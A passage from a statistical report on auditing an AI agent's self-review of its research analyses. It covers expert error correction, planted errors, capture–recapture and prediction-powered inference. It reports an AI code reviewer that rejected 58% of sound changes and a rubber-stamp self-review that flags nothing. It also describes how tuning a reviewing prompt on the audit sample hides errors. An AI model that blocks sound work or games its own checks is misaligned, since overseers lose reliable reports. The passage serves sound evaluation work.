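In the worked example, 5% of the passed analyses are wrong. If the experts who review them find 70% of wrong cases and reject 2% of sound ones, they will report an error rate of 0.7 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 3.5% + 1.9% = 5.4%. The correction recovers the true rate, (5.4% − 2%) / (70% − 2%) = 5%.

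The reported rate is close to the truth only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If these experts read all 1,800 passed analyses, they would miss 27 of the 90 errors and reject about 34 sound analyses. So about a third of the "errors" on their list would not be errors. At other true rates, the mistakes don't cancel:

| True error rate | Rate the experts report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
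| 1% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 15.6% |

Experts like these overstate an agent's error rate when it is below 6.25% and understate it when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern for AI judges. The experts also understate differences between agents. If a new version of the agent cuts the error rate fivefold, from 5% to 1%, the experts report that it only halved, from 5.4% to 2.7%.

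The correction matters most when what is being counted is rare. Kim and colleagues used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of criticisms made the same point. It identified 87.1% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. After correction, the match rate for pairs from two human reviewers was about 3%. The judge's uncorrected rate must have been nearly 6%, and about half of those matches must have been false.

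### What the correction costs

Correcting an estimate makes it less precise, because dividing by s − r magnifies the sampling error. With 200 expert reviews, the 5.4% estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the auditor knows the experts' error rates exactly, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points.

In practice, the auditor also has to estimate those rates from cases where the truth is known. Inserting known mistakes is one way to get wrong cases. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this extra uncertainty. With 20 known wrong cases and 50 known sound ones, the standard error rises to about 3.7 points, so when the corrected estimate is 5%, the true figure could easily be 0% or 12%.

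Most of the extra uncertainty comes from r. With only 50 sound cases, the auditor can't tell a false-rejection rate of 2% from one of 5%, and that difference changes the result a lot when 95% of analyses are sound. Lee and colleagues recommend using a small pilot to decide how many cases of each kind to add. In this example the best mix is about six sound cases for each wrong one, which may surprise an auditor who sees the exercise as a test of whether experts can find errors.

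*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that an automatic scorer found a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. The correction reduced this to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Because the interval includes zero, the corrected result doesn't establish which condition scored higher, and the paper concludes that it "cannot support a headline".

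The correction can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected figures for that dataset were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when s − r is small, which happens when reviewers reject wrong cases only slightly more often than sound ones. If the difference is zero, their verdicts carry no information about the error rate.

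An auditor who measures s and r once can use them for later audits only if they stay the same, and they may not. As agents improve, the obvious errors are likely to disappear first, leaving subtler ones that experts find less often.

### A clean sample judged by imperfect experts

The Rogan–Gladen correction is useless when reviewers report no errors, because it then estimates an error rate of zero or less, whatever the reviewers' own error rates are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an AI judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

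An upper bound still works, as long as it allows for the errors that experts miss. If experts find a share s of the errors, the chance that they report an error in a randomly chosen case is at least s × p. The chance that they report none in n cases is therefore at most (1 − s × p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s,

which is the usual bound divided by the detection rate. For 50 cases with no reported errors, the usual bound is 5.8%. If the experts find only half of the errors, the sample bounds the true rate only at about 11.6%. At a detection rate of 70%, the bound is 8.3%. The auditor can ignore false rejections here, because they would only make a clean sample less likely.

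The required sample grows in the same way when experts miss errors. Ruling out an error rate of 5% takes 59 clean reviews by perfect experts and 119 by experts who find half the errors. At three working days per review, that comes to 177 and 357 days. Training the experts or giving them longer on each case may take less total time than adding cases.

### Double review and adjudication

Another way to deal with mistakes is to have two experts review each case. The auditor then needs a rule for disagreements. A common rule is adjudication, in which a third expert reads the case and decides. The table compares the results of different rules, assuming each expert finds 70% of errors, rejects 2% of sound cases and makes mistakes independently of the others.

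| Rule | Errors found | Sound cases rejected | Reported rate when 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 70% | 2% | 5.4% |
| Wrong if either of two experts says so | 91% | 4% | 8.3% |
| Wrong only if both say so | 49% | 0.04% | 2.5% |
| Third expert of equal skill decides | 78% | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| Third expert who is always right decides | 91% | 0.04% | 4.6% |

Adjudication removes nearly all the false rejections and adds little work, because the first two experts disagree on only about 6% of cases. It can't catch errors that both of them missed, so 9% of the errors remain even with a perfect adjudicator.

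Double review halves the number of cases that the experts can cover. But with a very good adjudicator, 100 cases read twice give about the same precision as 200 cases read once and corrected for the experts' error rates, even if the auditor knows those rates exactly. When the rates are uncertain, double review is better. Double-reviewing only some of the sample, as Kim and colleagues did, takes less expert time and at least shows readers how much the experts disagree.

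The table is probably too optimistic, because people tend to make the same mistakes. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual workers were right 75.1% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote, with an average of 5.5 workers per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, evidently because some sentences were hard for almost everyone.

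### Latent-class models

Statisticians also have ways to estimate reviewers' error rates without knowing the truth about any case. They fit latent-class models, which treat the truth as a hidden variable, to find the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts.

Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979. It starts by provisionally accepting, say, the majority verdict on each case. It then estimates how often each reviewer departs from those verdicts, and uses these estimates to recalculate the probability that each case is wrong, giving more weight to reviewers who seem reliable. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Experts who are often in the minority end up with less influence.

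The method needs enough data to estimate its unknowns. Two reviewers who each say "wrong" or "sound" produce four possible combinations of verdicts, and so three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the true error rate and two error rates for each reviewer. This is why agreement between two scientists could not show how accurate they were. With three reviewers, there are seven independent proportions and seven unknowns, which is just enough.

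Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two reviewers can be enough to estimate reviewers' accuracy if they review two groups of cases with different true error rates. The two groups supply six proportions, and there are six unknowns if each reviewer is equally accurate in both groups. An auditor might use easy and hard tasks as the two groups, but experts probably find a smaller share of the errors in hard tasks, which would break that condition. If the agent's self-review is one of the two reviewers, the groups can't be the analyses it passed and the analyses it flagged, because its verdict would be the same throughout each group.

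In their standard form, both methods also assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent given the correct verdict. The models treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, so reviewers who share a mistake look accurate. This makes it risky to add AI reviewers to reach the required three. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers raised the same criticism about six times as often as two human reviewers did. This suggests that the AI reviewers look for similar things and may overlook similar things too, although shared criticisms aren't necessarily shared mistakes.

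### When the expert and the agent make the same mistake

Experts' mistakes can make the self-review look better or worse than it is, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes. Suppose experts read all 2,000 analyses in the worked example, find 70% of the errors, and wrongly reject 2% of the sound analyses. If all their mistakes are independent of the self-review's, its catch rate appears to be 47% instead of 57%, mainly because the sound analyses they reject count as errors it missed.

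Now suppose the experts never reject a sound analysis and still find 70% of the 210 errors, but the 63 they miss are all among the 90 that the self-review missed. They confirm all 120 of the errors that it flagged and find only 27 of the ones it passed:

| | Truth | What the experts report |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-error rate | 5% | 1.5% |
| Catch rate | 57% | 82% |
| Agreement rate | 91.5% | 94.7% |

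The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't fix this. Dividing 1.5% by the experts' overall detection rate of 70% gives 2.1%. This is still less than half the true rate, because the experts find only 30% of the errors among passed analyses. A second expert who missed the same errors would agree with the first, so no case would go to adjudication. A latent-class model would treat the 63 analyses as sound because every reviewer passed them, and there would be no way to detect the mistake from the data.

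Experts and agents can share a mistake because they learned the same flawed convention from the same textbooks, or because they rely on the same inputs, as the human and AI reviewers did in the study by Miao and colleagues. Auditors can reduce this risk by giving experts the raw data and code, having them recalculate key results with different software, and choosing experts from more than one field. To find out whether any shared mistakes remain, auditors need cases whose answers don't depend on either the experts' judgement or the agent's.

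## What can planted errors show that a random sample cannot?

An auditor can create a case with a known answer by taking an analysis that is probably sound, inserting a mistake, and seeing whether a reviewer finds it. Planting errors can also supply enough of them to measure the reviewer's catch rate. If 5% of an agent's analyses are wrong, a random sample of 100 contains about five errors. If the self-review flags three of them, its catch rate is 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 23% to 88%. Estimating a catch rate near 60% to within 10 points takes about 92 errors. Experts would have to read more than 1,800 randomly sampled analyses to find that many.

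An auditor can test the self-review on 92 planted errors without any expert reading, because the auditor already knows which analyses are wrong. If experts also review some of these analyses, the share of planted errors they find gives the detection rate needed to correct for errors they miss. But reviewing 20 planted errors takes one expert 60 working days, and if the expert found 14 of them, the detection rate could still be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

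### CRED: from 30% to 99%

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had 1,000 economics papers that AI had written between January and April 2026, and could not afford to have people check them all. To find out how far they could trust an AI checker instead, they built a benchmark called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), described in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026). Its codebook classifies the errors that can occur in studies of the effects of a policy, such as a tax or subsidy. The main test measures a checker's recall, the share of errors it catches, on papers that each have one known error.

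The first reasoning models, released about eighteen months before the study, detected around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models detected five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest cost of detecting half of the errors also fell roughly 90-fold in a year. The benchmark has now tested 80 configurations of models and software, which would hardly be possible if experts had to judge a new random sample for each one.

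The 99% applies only to papers with one error, of a kind in the codebook. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and real papers often do. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* on what happened when Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI checker on their 1,000 papers. It found no paper free of errors, and it found at least one severe error in 842. (Those are an AI checker's counts, so false alarms may have inflated them.)

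When a self-review only has to pass or flag the work, extra errors can make a flag more likely. If the review has an independent 80% chance of finding each of two errors, it misses both only 4% of the time. But if it finds only one, and the agent fixes that one and resubmits, the other may get through.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the checkers' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to decide when a paper needs no human review.

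Planted errors can't fully measure false alarms. If a checker reports a problem that nobody planted, it may be wrong, or it may have found a natural error that nobody knew about. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott therefore had an expert judge the findings separately to measure precision, the share of reported errors that are real. They did this for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, so the precision result doesn't apply to the model that reached 99%. *To Err Is Human* (2025) also measured precision with experts, who confirmed 263 (83%) of 316 mistakes that an AI checker had reported in published machine-learning papers.

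### An AI reviewer that stopped almost everything

In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) tested a pipeline whose agents write their own tools for analysing X-ray observations. Each new tool must pass automatic checks and then a code review by a model from a different developer. Zhou planted 65 defects, including invented values, a flipped sign and degrees confused with radians. The automatic checks stopped 18 of them, and the AI reviewer stopped 46 of the remaining 47.

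Zhou also submitted 69 changes with no planted defect, and the reviewer rejected 40 of them (58%). A reviewer that rejected 58% of submissions at random would have stopped about 27 of the 47 defects, so the raw count overstates how many defects the reviewer understood. Zhou had a language model read the reasons for the 46 rejections of changes with planted defects, and in 44 of them the reviewer had named the defect.

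In the worked example, a self-review with these rates would flag 207 of the 210 wrong analyses and about 1,038 of the 1,790 sound ones. Of the analyses it passed, 0.4% would be wrong, but it would agree with the experts only 48% of the time, and someone would have to check 1,245 flags. Any test with planted errors therefore needs unaltered cases too. Those cases may have flaws of their own. Most of the reviewer's objections to Zhou's 69 unaltered changes were about real weaknesses, usually in the software tests that came with the code.

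Planting errors also allows controlled experiments. Zhou planted four errors twice, once with a software test that exposed the error and once with a test that missed it. The automatic checks stopped all four errors when the test exposed them, but none when the test missed them. The AI reviewer then caught the four that got past the checks. With the AI review switched off, 46 of the 65 defects got through.

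The pipeline caught every defect with one of the automatic checks switched off, but only because the reviewer flagged the one defect it had previously let through, not because removing the check helped. Auditors should run such tests several times, because the same reviewer can give different verdicts on the same work.

### People looking for planted errors

Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. In a 1998 trial at the *BMJ*, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper, and reviewers noticed two on average. In a later trial at the same journal, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each paper. Reviewers found about three, and short training courses barely helped.

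Journal reviewers usually spend only hours on a paper and often don't see the data or code. Experts in a careful audit should do better. If they too found only a third of errors, 50 passed analyses with no reported errors would put the upper bound on the missed-error rate at about 17% instead of 5.8%.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran a small trial with an AI-written paper about a model their agent had built to predict how mutations affect proteins. They altered the paper so that it misrepresented the code or the logs, then gave eight reviewers an hour each to find the errors. Four reviewers had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full record of the agent's work and an AI "audit agent" that could search the record and answer questions about it.

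| | Paper and code only | With audit agent and full record |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Queen and colleagues summarise this as 14 times as many valid errors. But the ratio compares 14 finds with one, and a second find in the weaker group would have halved it. Even if every reviewer with the audit agent had done better than every reviewer without it, chance alone would produce that split one time in 70. The audit agent and the fuller record together probably do help, but the trial, which Queen and colleagues call preliminary, is far too small to establish by how much. The trial also can't separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the record.

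The result for the group without help is still worrying for anyone planning a quick expert check. Four people each spent an hour with the paper and the code, and together they found one planted error. Giving experts an audit agent could help them find more, but it makes their verdicts less independent of AI. In one session, the audit agent wrongly reported an error, then withdrew it when the reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure. A less careful reviewer might have accepted the false report.

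### Why natural errors may be harder to find

A planted error often contradicts something else in the record, whereas a natural one may not. Queen and colleagues also tested AI auditors working without human help, by altering 25 of 50 claims from an agent's research. The best auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the full record and 0.27 with only the report. The auditor did well mainly because it could compare each claim with what the agent had done. If an agent misunderstands the science, its code, logs and report may all contain the same error.

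Zhou's pipeline made a mistake of this kind. It found a strong correlation between the polarization of X-rays from black holes and the "hardness" of their spectra. But it had not corrected for gas that absorbs the softer X-rays, and the agents didn't notice. The absorption made one source look harder than it was, which contributed to the correlation. A reviewer's good score on planted coding defects is weak evidence that the reviewer would catch this mistake.

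AI auditors can find some errors that nobody planted. In another of Queen and colleagues' projects, an audit revealed that the agent had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters.

Natural errors have also survived the author's own checks, and authors check surprising results more carefully. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this on applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. Applicants did a coding task in which a simple mistake led to either an expected or an unexpected result, chosen at random. They were almost 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected. Errors left in finished work are therefore likely to produce plausible results, while an error planted at random may produce an absurd one.

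Planting an error can also leave clues that help a checker find it. *FinVerBench* (2026) inserts single random errors into companies' financial statements. Claude Sonnet 4 found all the errors it was tested on when the figures were unrounded, but only 79% when they were rounded, presumably because small mismatches no longer revealed the errors. Real misstatements can be even harder to find, since someone who inflates revenue may adjust the costs to match.

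The choice of errors can also favour the reviewer. Eleven of Zhou's 65 defects came from objections that the pipeline's AI reviewer had raised in earlier work. A test built from errors a reviewer has already caught leaves out the kinds it usually misses.

Tests on natural errors have given much lower scores, though they used older models. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 test on 83 published papers, the best model found 21% of the 91 errors, all of which were serious enough to have prompted a correction or retraction. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who gave several AI models four published theory papers with known errors. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers are too few to estimate a rate, and economic theory is a different task from policy evaluation.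 Toda's test therefore doesn't contradict the 99% from CRED, but it is a reason not to assume that the 99% applies elsewhere.

A difference between the mix of planted errors and the mix of real ones can be enough to mislead an auditor. Suppose the self-review in the worked example catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. If 45% of the agent's errors are obvious, the self-review catches 57% of them overall. If 80% of the planted errors are obvious, it catches 78% of those. An auditor who knows that 120 of the flagged analyses are wrong would then estimate 120 / 0.78, or about 154 errors, and conclude that 34 got through, when the real number is 90.

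The auditor can reduce this problem by reporting a separate catch rate for each kind of error, and by copying errors that experts have found in the agent's real work. It also helps to mix the planted cases in with ordinary ones, because reviewers who know they are taking a test may search harder than usual. (Someone then has to remove the planted cases before anybody relies on them.)

Another approach is to give the agent a problem with a known answer and check for mistakes it makes on its own. *CausalVerify* (2026) points out that real papers provide realistic tasks but rarely a unique correct answer to check code against, while synthetic data provide one but are less realistic. It includes 100 synthetic scenarios and pairs 23 real papers with synthetic "twins" that have the same research design. A fixed method determines the right estimate for each synthetic dataset, so the auditor can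 detect a wrong estimate without asking an expert. But this works only for mistakes that change the estimate, and a synthetic dataset may lack the oddities that cause mistakes in real ones.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture–recapture estimates the number of unseen errors without planting any. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch some, tag them, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. With errors, two reviewers search the same work independently. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is

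12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The two reviewers found 16 different errors between them, so an estimated four remain. With numbers this small, though, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

Planted errors can serve the same purpose as tagged fish in a population estimate. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 9 natural ones, their detection rate is 75%, which puts the total number of natural errors at about 12 (9 / 0.75). This assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

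With two reviewers, the estimate assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. If some errors are easier, both reviewers tend to find those, so the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 40 errors, 15 obvious and 25 subtle, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each obvious one and a 5% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each reviewer finds about 12 errors and they share about 7, which gives an estimate of 19, less than half the true number.

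The estimate can also be too high. Two reviewers with different specialities may find different errors, which makes the overlap between their findings small. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two reviewers seldom raise the same one.

An auditor could estimate the total number of errors from the overlap between the agent's self-review and the experts' review. In the worked example, the self-review flags 120 wrong analyses, and experts who find 70% of the errors and reject no sound analyses find 147. If the two reviews miss errors independently, 84 errors appear in both, and the estimate is 120 × 147 / 84 = 210, which is correct. But if the experts miss only errors that the self-review also missed, all 120 appear in both, and the estimate is 147, which includes only the errors the experts found.

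## Can the agent's own verdicts reduce the number of expert reviews?

Researchers who use AI judges mostly use expert review to decide whether to trust the judge. As Kim describes the practice, experts rate a sample of cases, and if their agreement with the judge clears a threshold, the study relies on the judge's ratings alone. Kim proposes using both sets of ratings, with the experts' verdicts as what the study is trying to estimate and the judge's verdicts as cheap extra data that make the estimate more precise.

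Licensing the agent's verdicts to replace expert reviews is risky because a high agreement rate is compatible with a large bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge's estimate of the error rate can be too high or too low by as much as its disagreement rate, which is 8.5 percentage points when agreement is 91.5%. In the worked example, 10.5% of the analyses are wrong, but the reluctant self-review flags 2% and the strict one flags 19%.

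In Arawjo's example with real data, six AI models from six providers graded 860 essays by students learning English. The models' average grades had "substantial" agreement with human ratings (weighted kappa of 0.66). In standard tests on the AI grades, essays on one topic scored significantly lower than essays on another (p = 0.0003). Trained raters had also graded all the essays, but their grades showed no significant difference between the topics. When Arawjo used 30 human ratings per topic to correct the AI grades, the false finding disappeared.

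### Correcting the agent's flag rate

The correction is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine predictions but few real measurements. When used to estimate an average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

Count a wrong or flagged analysis as 1 and a sound or passed one as 0. The true error rate is then the agent's average verdict plus the average difference between the truth and the agent's verdict. The auditor knows the first part for every case and estimates the second from the expert sample:

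estimated error rate = flag rate over all cases + average of (expert's verdict − agent's verdict) in the sample.

The difference is +1 for a missed error, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when the expert and the agent agree. Of the 2,000 analyses in the full table, the agent flags 10%, misses errors in 4.5% (90) and raises false alarms on 4% (80). The estimate is 10% + 4.5% − 4% = 10.5%, which is the true error rate.

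Correcting the agent's verdicts with a random sample of expert reviews gives the right estimate on average, however bad the self-review is, because the sample shows how wrong the verdicts are over the whole set. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't need separate estimates of a reviewer's error rates.

The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the verdicts / N),

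where n is the number of expert reviews and N is the number of cases with only an agent verdict. If the claim concerns just these 2,000 analyses, the second term drops out, because the auditor has every verdict. With 100 reviews, the standard error is then 2.92 percentage points, compared with 3.07 for the experts' verdicts alone. That is the precision of about 111 ordinary reviews, which is hardly worth the trouble.

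### Giving the agent's verdicts less weight

The basic version gains so little because it gives the agent's verdicts too much weight. Suppose a random sample of 100 analyses includes 14 flagged ones instead of the expected 10. The experts find 12 errors, 8 among the flagged analyses and 4 among the passed ones. The experts' verdicts alone give an error rate of 12%, which is probably too high because flagged analyses are overrepresented. The basic correction gives 10% + 4% − 6% = 8%. This corrects too far, because it removes one error for each of the four surplus flagged analyses, although only 60% of flagged analyses are wrong.

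Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ:

estimated error rate = experts' error rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate over all cases − flag rate in the sample).

With λ = 0, the agent's verdicts count for nothing. With λ = 1, this is the basic version. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, so the auditor can choose the one that gives the most precision:

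λ = Cov(expert, agent) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(agent)).

For pass/flag verdicts and a large N, this is the error rate among flagged cases minus the error rate among passed ones. In the example it is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The estimate from the unlucky sample becomes 12% − 0.55 × 4% = 9.8%, which is much closer to the true rate.

The best weight multiplies the variance of the experts-only estimate by about 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the agent's. Here ρ is 0.54 and ρ² is 0.29, so the standard error falls to 2.58 points. With the agent's verdicts included, 100 expert reviews give the same precision as about 140 without them (100 / 0.71). An auditor who needs only the precision of 100 experts-only reviews can stop at about 72, which saves 84 working days.

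Chen, Guo and Li (2026) point out in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that for two yes/no verdicts, no other unbiased method gives a more precise estimate from the same data than the tuned version of the correction, at least in large samples. The tuned version also gives nearly the same answer as weighting passed and flagged cases by their known totals. An auditor who stratifies by verdict before sampling does slightly better, since 100 reviews divided well between passed and flagged cases are as informative as 156 randomly sampled ones. The correction is therefore most useful when the sample already exists, or when the self-review produces a score instead of a yes/no verdict.

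### Agreement is a poor guide to the savings

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the correlation determines the best possible savings, and that the agreement rate puts no meaningful limit on them. The self-reviews from the earlier sections show how far apart the two can be:

| Self-review | Agreement | ρ² | 100 reviews are worth (basic) | 100 reviews are worth (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 0.29 | 111 | 141 |
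| Reluctant (flags 40) | 91.5% | 0.17 | 121 | 121 |
| Strict (flags 380) | 91.5% | 0.50 | 121 | 200 |
| Rubber stamp (flags none) | 89.5% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Original, with the better agent | 94.7% | 0.11 | 40 | 112 |

The last row has the highest agreement and almost the smallest gain. The self-review in that row raises more false alarms than correct ones, so the basic correction adds far more noise than it removes. As a result, 100 reviews with the correction are only as informative as 40 without it. The tuned version avoids this by giving the verdicts little weight.

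Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in medical data. They calculated how many expert labels a study would need with and without a model's predictions:

| Quantity to estimate | ρ² | Labels without predictions | Labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the shares of two cell types | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | under 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

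The melanoma model was reasonably good at ranking images by risk, but only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma. When the outcome is that rare, most alarms from even a decent model are false. A very good agent's errors are also rare, so its auditors should expect savings closer to the last row than the first.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no correction of this kind can cut the required number of expert labels by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This limit seems to fit self-review well, because the judge and the author are the same model. Checking may be easier than doing, so the limit may not apply strictly. (In the example, the self-review is right 91.5% of the time and the agent 89.5%.) But planning for more than a twofold gain would be optimistic.

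A plain pass/flag verdict can help estimate the true error rate, but not the missed-error rate, because every passed analysis has the same verdict. The auditor needs something that varies among the passed analyses, such as the agent's confidence. Suppose again that the agent was unsure about 300 passed analyses, which contain 60 of the 90 missed errors. Using this information to correct the estimate from a random sample of 100 passed analyses makes it about as precise as an uncorrected estimate from 110. Sampling the unsure cases more heavily improves precision more.

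### Kim's sample sizes

Kim reaches a similar result by a different method, a *doubly robust* estimator from the statistics of missing data. Here the missing data are the expert verdicts that nobody had time to collect.

The estimator first uses the agent's verdict on each analysis to predict the expert's verdict, and sums the predictions. In the example, it predicts 0.6 for a flagged analysis and 0.05 for a passed one. For each analysis that an expert has read, it then adds the expert's verdict minus the prediction, divided by the analysis's chance of selection. If that chance is 5%, each difference counts 20 times because it represents 20 analyses. The estimate is the final sum divided by the total number of analyses.

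A "doubly robust" estimate is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. The auditor sets the selection chances, so bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

Kim uses the variance of this estimator to plan a study. Let n* be the number of reviews that the auditor would need from experts alone, and N the total number of cases, all with agent verdicts. For a simple random sample, Kim's equation rearranges to

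n = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N).

In Kim's main example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70. With 2,000 cases, 65 expert reviews are enough. At three days each, the reviews would take 195 working days instead of 600.

A ρ² of 0.70 is hard for a self-review to reach, though. To reach it while still flagging 200 analyses, the self-review in the worked example would have to catch 175 of the 210 errors instead of 120. With the self-review's actual ρ² of 0.29, the auditor needs about 146 reviews instead of 200.

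Running the agent on more cases can't make up for weak verdicts. As N grows, the number of expert reviews falls towards a floor of n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 in Kim's example and 142 in the worked example. With a target of 100 reviews and a ρ² of 0.8, doubling the cases from 200 to 400 cuts the reviews from 33 to 25. With a ρ² of 0.1, the same doubling only cuts them from 95 to 92. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the gains levelled off at 10 to 20 unreviewed cases for each reviewed one.

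An auditor can also send more reviews to the kinds of work where the agent's verdicts are less informative. Kim considers two groups of 500 cases, with ρ² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best split is 33 reviews in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in all. Reviewing both groups at the same rate takes about 101 for the same precision, so the saving is small. The saving was 12.9% in Kim's most favourable comparison (0.8 against 0.1) and just over 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. A bad split can need many more reviews, since 195 of them, with 150 in the first group and 45 in the second, give no more precision than the best split of 94.

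### Small samples

The auditor doesn't know the best weight and must estimate it from the same few expert reviews. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic say that their tuned intervals always improve on intervals from the labelled data alone, but the proof assumes a large sample. Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean* that the tuned method can do worse than ignoring the predictions when there are very few labels. The weight is the slope of a regression line, and a slope fitted to a handful of points can be badly wrong. One of Eyre and Madras's remedies is ridge regression, which pulls the weight towards zero.

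Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.19 with 30 labels. The example's correlation of 0.54 is well above that. But pass/flag verdicts don't follow a bell curve. For these, no method was best across the whole range of judges the paper illustrates with 20 labels, though the tuned version was with 50.

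In the worked example, 30 reviews should in theory be as informative as 42 without the agent's verdicts. But a sample of 30 contains only about three flagged analyses, and half of the weight depends on them. Allowing for the resulting uncertainty in the weight lowers the figure from 42 to about 38, by a standard approximation.

The intervals can also be too narrow. In a test by Mani and colleagues on protein data, with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 87% of the time. The usual calculation chooses the weight that makes the sample look least variable, then treats that weight as if it had been known in advance. The auditor can reduce this problem by cross-fitting, which means splitting the reviewed cases in half, estimating the weight on each half and applying it to the other, then averaging the results.

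Arawjo built a software package, evalstats, to handle these problems automatically. It shrinks the weight when there are few labels and accounts for the remaining uncertainty. Arawjo tested nine corrected significance tests in about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference. The corrected tests kept the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%, but tests on uncorrected AI scores often did not. For pass/fail data, uncorrected scores from one simulated judge led to false findings about 37% of the time, even though the judge had a kappa of 0.81.

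Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels for each condition (each agent or version under comparison). The software's minimum of 15 cases also applies to expert labels. The judge should have a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the expert labels as useful as about one and a half times as many labels without the judge. Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. The self-review in the example has a ρ² between 0.2 and 0.4.

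Even an acceptable judge adds little to a small sample. At a ρ² of 0.4, 30 labels and 300 judge scores are about as informative as 47 labels alone. Avoiding 17 labels may not justify the added complexity for someone grading short essays, but it would save 51 working days for an auditor whose experts need three days per case.

The basic correction can understate uncertainty when the experts agree with the self-review on every case in a small sample. In the worked example, there is a 7% chance that they agree on all 30 cases they read. Every difference is then zero, so the correction gives an error rate of 10% with no uncertainty from the expert sample. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the calculation, one missed error and one false alarm, and disclosing them. An auditor who wants an upper limit on the missed-error rate should instead use the exact bound from the passed cases.

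### What the method requires

The cases experts review must still be chosen at random, and nobody may use them to improve the self-review. If developers study the disagreements and rewrite the reviewing prompt until the self-review matches the experts on all 100 cases, the correction falls to zero, although the self-review may be no better on the other 1,900. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments to the prompt as cheating and advises tuning on a separate set of cases.

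Planning also requires a value for ρ² before the main review begins, usually from a pilot. Kim warns that if the pilot overestimates ρ², the auditor will plan too few reviews. If an auditor plans for 0.70 and the real figure is 0.29, the 65 reviews are worth about 90 instead of 200. The auditor will be able to see the mistake, because the final interval will be wider than planned. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value, or trying several.

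The method also takes the experts' verdicts as the truth, so their mistakes carry over into the estimate.

Using the agent's verdicts this way still estimates only an average. An auditor might establish more precisely that about 210 of the 2,000 analyses are wrong and that about 90 of those passed, but would not know which 90. Lowering the risk of relying on a single passed analysis requires a better agent, a better self-review or an expert who reads that analysis.

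## When can checking stop, and when must it be repeated?

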